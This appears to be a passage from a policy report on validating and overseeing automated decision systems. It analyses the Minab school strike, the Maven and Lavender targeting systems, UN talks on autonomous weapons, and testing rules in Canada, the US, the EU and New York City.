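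Several cases support the usual reply that well-designed review catches errors. In Idaho, 62% of care budgets went up after human reconsideration. Michigan's unemployment agency reversed 70% of the fraud findings it re-examined. The Dane County judge made fewer errors than the bail tool would have made alone. In each case, the reviewers could use facts beyond the output.

But these successes don't fully answer Green's argument. Michigan's agency re-examined its findings only after it had taken people's money, and a higher budget in Idaho doesn't prove the original figure was wrong. Dutch probation officers were supposed to use their own judgment alongside OxRec's scores, but they worked with a faulty version of the tool for years before inspectors found the errors. Green's argument is therefore a convincing case against relying on reviewers alone, but not against having them.

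His point about blame also holds when reviewers are good at their job. A reviewer who corrects the same error in fifty files has protected fifty people, but only the agency can fix the tool or stop using it. If the agency records each correction and the reason for it, a court can later see that the reviewer found the fault and that the agency kept using the tool.

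## Military targeting: testing before use and explanation afterwards

Because no appeal can undo a death, the people an army might attack by mistake depend on the checks it makes before the strike.

### Autonomous weapons and targeting software

An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Once someone activates it, it attacks when its sensors detect something that fits a stored description of a target. As News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, the person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Such a weapon doesn't have to use AI. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can automatically shoot down anything that approaches the way a missile does. A drone with modern software may still leave every decision about targets to its pilot.

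A decision-support system for targeting gives people information to help them decide what to attack, but doesn't fire weapons itself. For example, the US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence and presents the result to planners and commanders, according to The New Indian Express.

An officer who spends a few seconds approving each target that software suggests has little more control over the outcome than one who switches on an autonomous weapon. But the distinction matters in law, because governments have written most of their rules on military AI for weapons, and software that only suggests targets may fall outside them.

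### What the law asks of an attacker

A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the main duties. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but the basic duties bind them as customary law.

The duty of *distinction* allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians or civilian objects such as schools. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Attackers must also take *precautions*, such as doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military and calling off the attack if it turns out not to be.

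A mistake about distinction also distorts the judgment of proportionality. If planners believe that a school is a barracks, they expect no harm to children, so the strike looks proportionate. Only the duty to verify the target can then prevent the attack.

The law judges commanders by what they knew at the time and what they could feasibly have found out, so a mistaken attack isn't always a violation. A soldier under fire may have seconds to look, while someone planning to bomb a fixed building usually has longer. The law doesn't require the commander to understand how software ranked the target in either case. But someone still has to check what is there, because a high ranking isn't verification.

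### Reviews and tests of new weapons

Article 36 of the same treaty requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself and need not publish the result. The United States is not bound by Article 36 but has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s.

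Whether Article 36 covers decision-support software is unsettled. On a narrow reading it doesn't, because the software itself injures nobody. The lawyer Klaudia Klonowska has argued for reviewing such systems because they shape the decision to attack. That seems the better view, since a planner who relies on a faulty target list can bomb the wrong building with a lawful missile. But a state that prefers the narrow reading can skip the review, probably without outsiders ever knowing.

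The most detailed American testing rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Developers must verify and validate the hardware and software, look for unexpected behaviour, and test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request instructions.

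After the first round of tests, testers must confirm that the safety features still work whenever the software changes, and they must test a weapon again if machine learning has changed its behaviour. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

This standard is demanding by civilian norms. A rule requiring someone to retest OxRec after installing it would have helped Dutch probation officers. But the directive covers weapon systems, and a program that helps a planner choose which building to attack isn't obviously a weapon system. An army can therefore test a missile thoroughly under these rules without testing the software that helped choose its target.

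### Why targeting systems are hard to validate

Validating a bail score requires test cases that have known outcomes and resemble the cases it will be used on. War makes both conditions hard to meet. An enemy who learns that a system looks for a certain kind of truck will switch to another, or park decoys. The system's error rate last month may then be a poor predictor of this month's.

It is also hard to establish whether a target was correctly identified, because the attack leaves the building in rubble and the attacker may have nobody on the ground. Analysts who want to know whether a dead man was a fighter may have only the intelligence that led to the attack. If they check the system's decision against that same intelligence, an error in it can make a wrong decision look correct. They learn even less about the military sites that the system missed.

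Serious mistakes may also be too rare for a small test to find. Suppose analysts check 100 randomly chosen records in a target database and find no errors. If 3% of the records were wrong, the analysts would still have about a 5% chance of finding none (0.97^100). The check therefore can't confidently rule out an error rate just under 3%, which would mean nearly 30 wrong sites on a list of 1,000 targets.

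Armies have good reasons to keep test results secret, since an enemy could use them to find weaknesses. But secrecy prevents the kind of independent checks that exposed faults in OxRec and in New York's DNA software. Companies may also update the software during the war, so even a good test may apply only to a version that nobody uses any more. Validation is still possible in principle. An army can build a test range with decoys and civilian buildings, or test its staff with planted errors, as an agency can.

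### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. As of October, the Pentagon had not released its investigation, so accounts of the cause rely largely on unnamed officials. Bloomberg's account covers the role of AI most fully, and CNN's has more on the databases.

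The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show the school and base in one compound in 2013. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the base was still active and less than 100 yards away. But the school was easy to recognise. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* mentions painted walls, play areas and sports fields, and a satellite image from December 2025 shows dozens of children in the yard.

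An American intelligence analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as an IRGC facility.

As the war approached, analysts had thousands of records to update. They started with moving targets and sites that threatened US forces, leaving fixed buildings for later, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026). The record for the IRGC facility beside the school was more than ten years old, and they never reached it. The Pentagon was moving from an older database, which depends on manual entry, to a newer one that uses AI, and both displayed warnings that such information needed checking before use. Only a senior officer could add a target to the strike list. CNN's sources said that senior commanders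 bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

Staff were in a hurry because diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before the attack. Bloomberg's sources said they had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days, and US forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Maven helped assemble the intelligence and prioritize targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published the claim that such tools can do in seconds what used to take hours or days.

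Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, legal advisers and commanders then reviewed the proposed target, and all reportedly had high confidence that the site was military. Their judgments were in one respect less independent than they looked. If five reviewers each had a separate one-in-five chance of missing an error, all five would miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But they may all miss it if they consult the same wrong record, and a sixth reviewer would hardly help.

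Specialists in preventing civilian harm assess who lives, works or studies near a target. At Central Command, which ran the war, cuts had reduced their team from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

The missiles hit at about 10:45 a.m. Officials cited by Bloomberg counted two, while a legal analysis in Just Security describes three strikes. Sources also disagree on the death toll. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, and Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. A letter from US senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites reports of about 120 children among at least 175 dead. A UN fact-finding mission put the total at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

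### How much was Maven to blame?

In March, The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software caused the mistake. It said Anthropic's language model, Claude, worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was an unlikely cause and that human error was more likely.

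Bloomberg's later account gives AI a larger role. According to Hindustan Times, officials said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, the company built tools for Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it.

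The two accounts can be reconciled. People failed to update the record, and people ignored the warnings, as the officials suggested in March. But staff who thought the software was checking the records had less reason to check them themselves. If Palantir is right about what its product was for, the product worked as intended and its users misunderstood its purpose.

Retellings of Bloomberg's report also differ on a more important point, whether Maven recommended the school site as a target. EconoTimes writes that it did. The New Indian Express says only that the site's existing classification entered Maven, which then helped to prioritise targets, and that the evidence doesn't show that AI independently decided to attack a school. Commanders, officials and a software supplier all have an interest in who is blamed, so it would be unwise to settle this from unnamed sources. The inquiry's full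 report, with Maven's logs, might settle it.

### Would an explainable model have prevented the strike?

If the reports are accurate, a faithful explanation of why Maven ranked the site highly probably would not have exposed the error. Suppose the explanation had been "listed as an IRGC facility, close to a naval base". It would have described the ranking accurately and strengthened the reviewers' confidence. A counterfactual such as "This site would not be on the list if the database classified it as a school" would also have been true, but it would not have revealed that the site was a school. The refused loan applicant had the same problem with her outdated income, but she knew her real salary, whereas nobody in Minab could read the target file and object.

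Displaying where each fact came from and when someone last checked it would have been more useful, but it might not have stopped the commanders, who reportedly went ahead despite database warnings that records were out of date. A rule that nobody may approve an expired record until someone has looked at a recent image would have been harder to ignore.

Such a rule takes time to follow, though perhaps less than it seems. If checking recent images of one site takes an hour, which is only a guess, checking 1,000 sites would take 1,000 hours, or 40 hours each for 25 analysts. The planners may not have had 25 analysts to spare. They could also have struck fewer targets on the first day, and the duty to verify a target is a reason to do so when the target is a fixed building.

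Staff needed to know that Maven was not designed to find stale records, but did not know it. A page in a manual could have stated this without explaining anything about Maven's models.

Testing the whole process would also have had a good chance of finding the weakness. Testers could have put 20 sites converted from military to civilian use on a practice target list and counted how many were still on it after every review. Testing Maven alone might have found nothing, especially if the testers had taken the database's classifications as the correct answers and so counted the Minab site as a success.

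Palantir's new tools need the same kind of test. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 outdated records, and the tool flags 15 of them along with 50 accurate ones. Analysts can examine 65 files instead of 1,000. But the five outdated records it missed remain on the list, and reviewers may trust the list more because the software has checked it.

This reasoning applies only if the error was in the record. If a model had instead inferred from images or intercepted messages that the school was a military site, an explanation might have let an analyst see that the inference was weak and reject it.

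### Lavender and the selection of people

The reports about Israel's Lavender system describe an error of that second kind. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At one point, they said, it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The clues reportedly included sharing a messaging group with a known militant and changing phones or addresses often. Officers said they typically spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

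The army denied this, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Nobody outside the army can inspect the system to check which account is correct. The magazines' account is detailed and draws on several sources, but they are anonymous and may not have seen every stage of the process.

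The magazines also reported that the army approved Lavender for wide use after checking a random sample of several hundred names and finding that it was right about 90% of them. If 30 names in a sample of 300 were wrong, the error rate would be 10%, plus or minus about three and a half percentage points. For 37,000 people, that would mean between 2,400 and 5,000 wrongly marked. This estimate assumes that the checkers knew the truth about each person in the sample. If they relied on the same phone records as the software, the real error rate could be higher. The number of people attacked because of an error is unknown.

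The reported test had some value, but as with the fraud flags, whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what people do with the system's output. If officers approve attacks after a 20-second check, they must expect roughly one in ten of their targets to be the wrong person.

Here an explanation could have helped an officer who had time to read it. Civilians in Gaza also changed phones and addresses often because the war kept displacing them, so an officer who saw that a man's rating rested on those changes would have had good reason to doubt it. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police and rescue workers whose communications resembled those of militants, or people who shared a militant's name. Seeing what a rating was based on makes such mistakes easy to understand.

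### Must military AI be explainable?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons if people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. It argues that a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will strike can't judge, as the law requires, whether the attack will spare civilians or cause excessive harm, and so can't lawfully order it.

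The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, are less strict. Under them, AI should be "traceable", meaning that the relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. Directive 3000.09 similarly calls for technologies and data that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Neither clearly requires a reason for each output, and both may be satisfied when a developer understands the system but the officer using it does not.

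In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2024), the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood criticised the emphasis on explainability. He argues that many autonomous weapons contain no AI and that most of the rest use AI simple enough to explain. When a system is opaque, he says, explanations mainly help the people who design and repair it, while those who use it in the field benefit more from training with it and learning when it fails. He also warns that users may trust a system too much because it comes with explanations. Wood objects to the belief that explainability is the main thing that makes a weapon safe to use, not to explainable AI itself.

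The experiment with Israeli soldiers gives his warning some support, since more detailed information made participants more willing to approve strikes that AI had suggested, whether or not this was justified. Minab also supports it, because users were mistaken about what Maven checked. His claim that most military AI is simple looks weaker for targeting software than for weapons. If The New York Times is right that a large language model worked with Maven, no one can yet fully explain part of that process.

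Separating prediction from explanation resolves much of the disagreement. Under the ICRC's legal argument, a commander must know what a weapon will do, and good tests can show this without revealing how the weapon works. A mine-clearing robot with an opaque vision system could pass such tests. The argument doesn't show that the commander also needs reasons for each output. Those reasons matter more when the tests are weak, as they often are in war, because an officer then has little other evidence. They also matter after an attack, when investigators need to find the fault. Investigators resemble the designers and repairers Wood has in mind, so even his view gives armies a reason to keep systems traceable.

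### What victims are owed afterwards

Survivors and relatives still have an interest in learning why an attack happened, having the attacker admit it and receiving compensation. Customary law requires states to investigate suspected war crimes by their forces and to make reparation for violations. When a mistake breaks no law, the United States sometimes makes condolence payments without accepting liability.

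The American response to an earlier attack gives some idea of what is possible. In October 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The American commander there acknowledged the mistake within days. The following April, the Pentagon published a redacted investigation and disciplined 16 people, though it charged nobody with a crime. It offered families $6,000 for each person killed. The response was hardly a model, since Médecins Sans Frontières never got the independent inquiry it wanted, but the families had an official account within seven months.

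The families in Minab have had much less explanation. On 7 March President Trump said, without evidence, that the attack was "done by Iran", ProPublica reported. The Associated Press (2026) found in July that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Trump later said it was "possible" that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was responsible, but doubted there could be a conclusive report.

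The military's investigation has also left out a standard step. After a strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. The first two, completed within a week, indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews all relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* reports that nobody had ordered this stage as of early July. One of Cohen's sources said Central Command had "locked down" interviews with the people involved, which other commanders could have used to avoid similar mistakes. A US official said a separate, independent inquiry had replaced the third stage. That inquiry reached Central Command in April, and the official attributed the later delay to failures going back years.

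Some of this delay may be justified, because it takes time to trace failures in several databases over a decade. An election seems harder to justify as a reason to wait. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited sources who said the Pentagon intended to hold the report until after the midterms at the earliest. No final decision had been made on timing, and both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force the report's release. The House version would give its armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion, but the families might still not see it.

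Others have reached conclusions without the report. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the reported use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the finding is not binding, though it could support a later prosecution.

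A court would have to decide what commanders knew when they approved the target. If nobody could have known that the record was wrong, the strike might be a tragic but lawful mistake. If commanders saw a warning and dismissed it to save time, a defence of mistake would be much weaker. Whether the strike was a war crime would still depend on whether the court accepts recklessness as enough to prove intent, which lawyers disagree about.

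The records needed to investigate an attack afterwards are fairly simple. An army can save the target file as it stood at approval, including the age of each source, the warnings on the screen, the software's output and the name of anyone who overrode a warning. Investigators could then learn a good deal about an opaque system's part in the attack without having to explain its inner workings. Much of this can stay secret while the war lasts, as long as an investigator from outside the chain of command can see it. Relatives could also learn from the files whether anyone tried to find out who was in the building.

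### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts has two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate and pointed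 out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A treaty without those three would bind few of the armies best able to build such weapons. A weaker treaty that they accept could have more effect on what happens in war, but only if it keeps some duty to test and control the weapons. The experts had agreed on possible elements of an instrument before the conference, so the dispute is partly about whether states will accept being bound by rules they helped to write.

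The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to limit the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asks for much the same. These proposals would matter a great deal if armies let weapons choose their own targets. But officials say people reviewed and approved the target in Minab, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not have applied to that strike.

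## Conditions imposed before a system may be used

States usually review new weapons in secret, but anyone can read the rules an agency or employer must follow before using a civilian system on people.

| Rules | Who tests | Standard | Who sees the result | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The department, plus outside experts for riskier systems | Duties that grow with the system's impact | The public | Whatever measures the Treasury Board thinks appropriate |
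| US memorandum M-25-21 | The agency, plus a reviewer from inside it | Minimum practices, but no required accuracy | The agency and the White House budget office; the public sees summaries of exceptions | The agency must stop using the system or waive the requirement |
| EU AI Act | Usually the company that makes the system | Duties on data, accuracy, records and human oversight | Regulators; the public usually sees a register entry | Regulators can order changes or withdrawal and impose fines |
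| New York City's Local Law 144 | An independent auditor whom the employer engages | Selection rates by group, with no pass mark | The public sees a summary | No penalty for a bad result; fines for having no audit |

### Canada's impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that a federal department uses to make an administrative decision about someone or a related assessment. It applies to systems based on fixed rules as well as machine learning.

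Before using a system, the department fills in a questionnaire and publishes the results. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and the percentage of those points scored determines which of four levels the system falls into. Another 41 questions are about safeguards. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards can take 15% off its risk score.

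Suppose a benefits system scores 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it in Level III (high impact). The deduction for good answers about safeguards lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, so it drops to Level II. In the directive's April 2023 version, a Level III system needs a review by at least two experts and approval from the head of the department, and a human must make the final decision. A Level II system needs a review by only one expert and can decide without a human, so the deduction can remove one of the most important safeguards.

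Departments also score themselves, and the instructions tell them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. On the risk questions, this makes a system appear less risky when the department knows less about it. Publishing the answers helps because outsiders can dispute them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that a senior official also approve a summary of how the system meets the rules and send it to the secretariat before launch. The questionnaire's instructions now cite a clause with the same number as this proposal, which suggests that the government adopted it in some form.

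The directive also requires a department that buys proprietary software to keep the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it. Houston's school district had no access to the code behind its teacher scores.

### M-25-21 and its exceptions

US federal agencies follow a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued on 3 April 2025. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) defines AI as *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not a human oversees it. The memo lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including bail, identifying criminal suspects, federal hiring and detecting benefit fraud.

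Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. An agency that can't see a vendor's code or model must test it some other way, for example by running cases through it and examining the outputs. But the memo sets no maximum error rate, so an official could accept the risk of a model that is usually wrong when it flags someone.

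Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The waiver can continue indefinitely if the officer recertifies it every year. Small, temporary pilots are exempt. An agency can also decide that a listed use isn't high-impact, if it documents the decision.

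Agencies must normally publish summaries of these waivers and decisions, but not their tests or impact assessments. Readers can therefore see where an agency has excused itself from a requirement, but not whether the systems it considers compliant actually work. A short list of waivers would thus be weak evidence that the checks are effective.

The memo also doesn't cover systems that only follow rules written by people. Robodebt's income averaging was such a rule, so a similar American scheme could fall outside the memo. The memo also excludes AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes military command and control. Targeting software such as Maven would presumably fall into this category, even though the memo's list of high-impact uses includes attacks that could seriously injure people.

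### The EU's postponed duties

The AI Act places most of its duties for high-risk systems on the companies that make them. A company must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the company checks its own compliance and then registers the system. Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

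Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment delayed them. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026).

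The official reason for the delay is that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. That is fair, since a company can hardly show that its system is accurate enough if nobody has settled how to measure accuracy. But the Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their makers later change them significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply, but the delay lets more private-sector systems into use without these checks.

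Colorado abandoned its planned risk assessments altogether when it replaced its 2024 law, as National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) recounts.

### New York's bias audits

New York City has applied such a check to private companies the longest. Since July 2023, employers there may not use an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains the main measure, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70.

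No ratio counts as a failure, and the city's guidance says employers don't have to act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. The audit also doesn't test whether the tool picks good workers, so a useless program that chose applicants at random would still have ratios close to 1. Because the audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, it would miss the kinds of age and disability discrimination alleged against Workday. Auditors decide for themselves how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

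In December 2025 New York State wrote disparate impact into its human rights law, and a rejected applicant could use a low published ratio as evidence. This gives employers a reason to fix a biased tool, but also a reason to decide that the audit law doesn't cover them, since they make that decision themselves. The audit law applies only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment, for instance because the employer gives its output more weight than any other criterion.

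For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. An employer with no posted audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. A job applicant can't tell which, and the counts don't show how many employers complied. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system.

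The state comptroller found in a December 2025 report that the city was enforcing the law badly, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department.

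The department promised to improve, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts tougher enforcement because the department now has more staff and a new data-analysis division. WilmerHale is a law firm that advises companies on such risks, and its prediction doesn't show that the audits have improved.

New York City has had similar trouble overseeing its own systems. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still lacked a complete list of the AI tools its agencies use, and that some of its risk assessments were voluntary. Without a complete list, the city can't be sure that every tool is tested.

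New York's record is good evidence that a duty to test achieves little when the people bound by it decide whether it applies and officials rarely check. But it can't show whether well-enforced audits would make hiring fairer. Finding out would require comparing who gets hired at audited and unaudited employers.

### Who should bear the burden of proof?

When nobody yet knows whether a new system works, one possible rule is to allow its use until someone shows that it is harmful. The best argument for this rule is that waiting can hurt people too. Suppose benefits officials wrongly refuse 8% of 100,000 valid claims a year, and a developer says its model would wrongly refuse only 5%. If the developer is right, spending a year on tests before using the model means 3,000 more wrong refusals.

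But if the model refuses 12% and the agency takes a year to notice, using it immediately causes 4,000 more wrong refusals. On these figures, immediate use does less harm on average only if the developer has at least a 57% chance of being right. If the agency takes four years to notice, roughly as long as Robodebt ran, the required chance rises to 84%. The main drawback of the permissive rule is that the people harmed have to find the evidence, although the agency holds most of it.

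Under the opposite rule, an agency may use a system for a given purpose only after showing that the system is valid for that purpose. The best argument for this rule is that the agency can test the model far more easily than a claimant can, as the Michigan case showed.

The main drawback of requiring proof is that a worse human process may continue in the meantime. An agency can reduce this problem by running the model on current claims without showing officials the results, then comparing both sets of decisions with a careful review of a random sample. The standard should be whether the model improves on the existing process, because demanding near-perfection would leave decisions with officials who make more mistakes.

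A third possibility is to ban automating certain decisions outright. The AI Act already bans systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The best argument for such bans is Weizenbaum's, that people ought to make some decisions themselves however well a system performs. A ban may also be simpler to enforce than a duty to test, because officials don't have to judge the quality of an audit.

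A ban keeps the human process even when it is known to be worse. In the earlier bail example, choosing the less accurate method meant jailing 200 more people needlessly, and a ban would rule out the better method permanently. An agency can also evade a ban by having an employee approve every output. Some mistakes are irreversible, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence before a system is used. It is a weaker reason for a ban, because human mistakes can be irreversible too.

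Requiring proof first seems the best of the three rules for decisions about benefits, jobs and bail, because mistakes are serious and the institution controls most of the evidence. The permissive rule is reasonable when mistakes are minor and quickly noticed, as when software sends a form to the wrong office.

### What a benefit-fraud model would need

Take the earlier model that flags 6,500 of 100,000 claims, about a quarter of them correctly. Under a rule requiring proof first, the agency would have to produce these documents before using it:

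1. A statement of what the model predicts, what happens after a flag and which law allows this.
2. A description of the data, including how old the records are and how often they are wrong.
3. A validation report on the agency's own recent claims, with error rates for different groups and a comparison with caseworkers and a simple readable formula.
4. A verification record showing that the installed software is the version tested, with some cases worked out by hand.
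5. A review plan stating how long investigators have for each file, what they see and how many planted errors they caught in a trial.
6. The notice that a claimant will receive, and a procedure for correcting records and appealing before payments stop.
7. The vendor's contract, with the agency's right to test the software and let others audit it.
8. A monitoring plan with dates for new tests and results that would make the agency suspend the model.
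9. An independent reviewer's report and the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

M-25-21 already requires several of these, including a description of the data, a schedule for reassessment, an independent review and a signature. The agency could publish most of the documents without revealing which facts trigger a flag.

The validation report would be the hardest to produce, because the agency has to look for fraud among people the model didn't flag. If it investigated 1,000 of them at random, it would expect to find about four frauds. A count that small would be consistent with the model catching anywhere from 63% to 94% of all fraud. Investigating 10,000 would narrow the range to about 75% to 85%, but nearly all of the people investigated would be honest.

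The agency could reasonably accept the smaller sample, since missed fraud costs it money but doesn't harm a claimant. It needs a much more precise figure for wrong flags. That figure is easier to get because investigators can check every flagged file during the trial.

Approval would also have to specify how the system may be used. The results could justify sending flagged files to investigators but not stopping payments automatically, since most of the people flagged are honest. If the agency later wanted to stop payments automatically when a file is flagged, it would need a new approval, even if the software had not changed.
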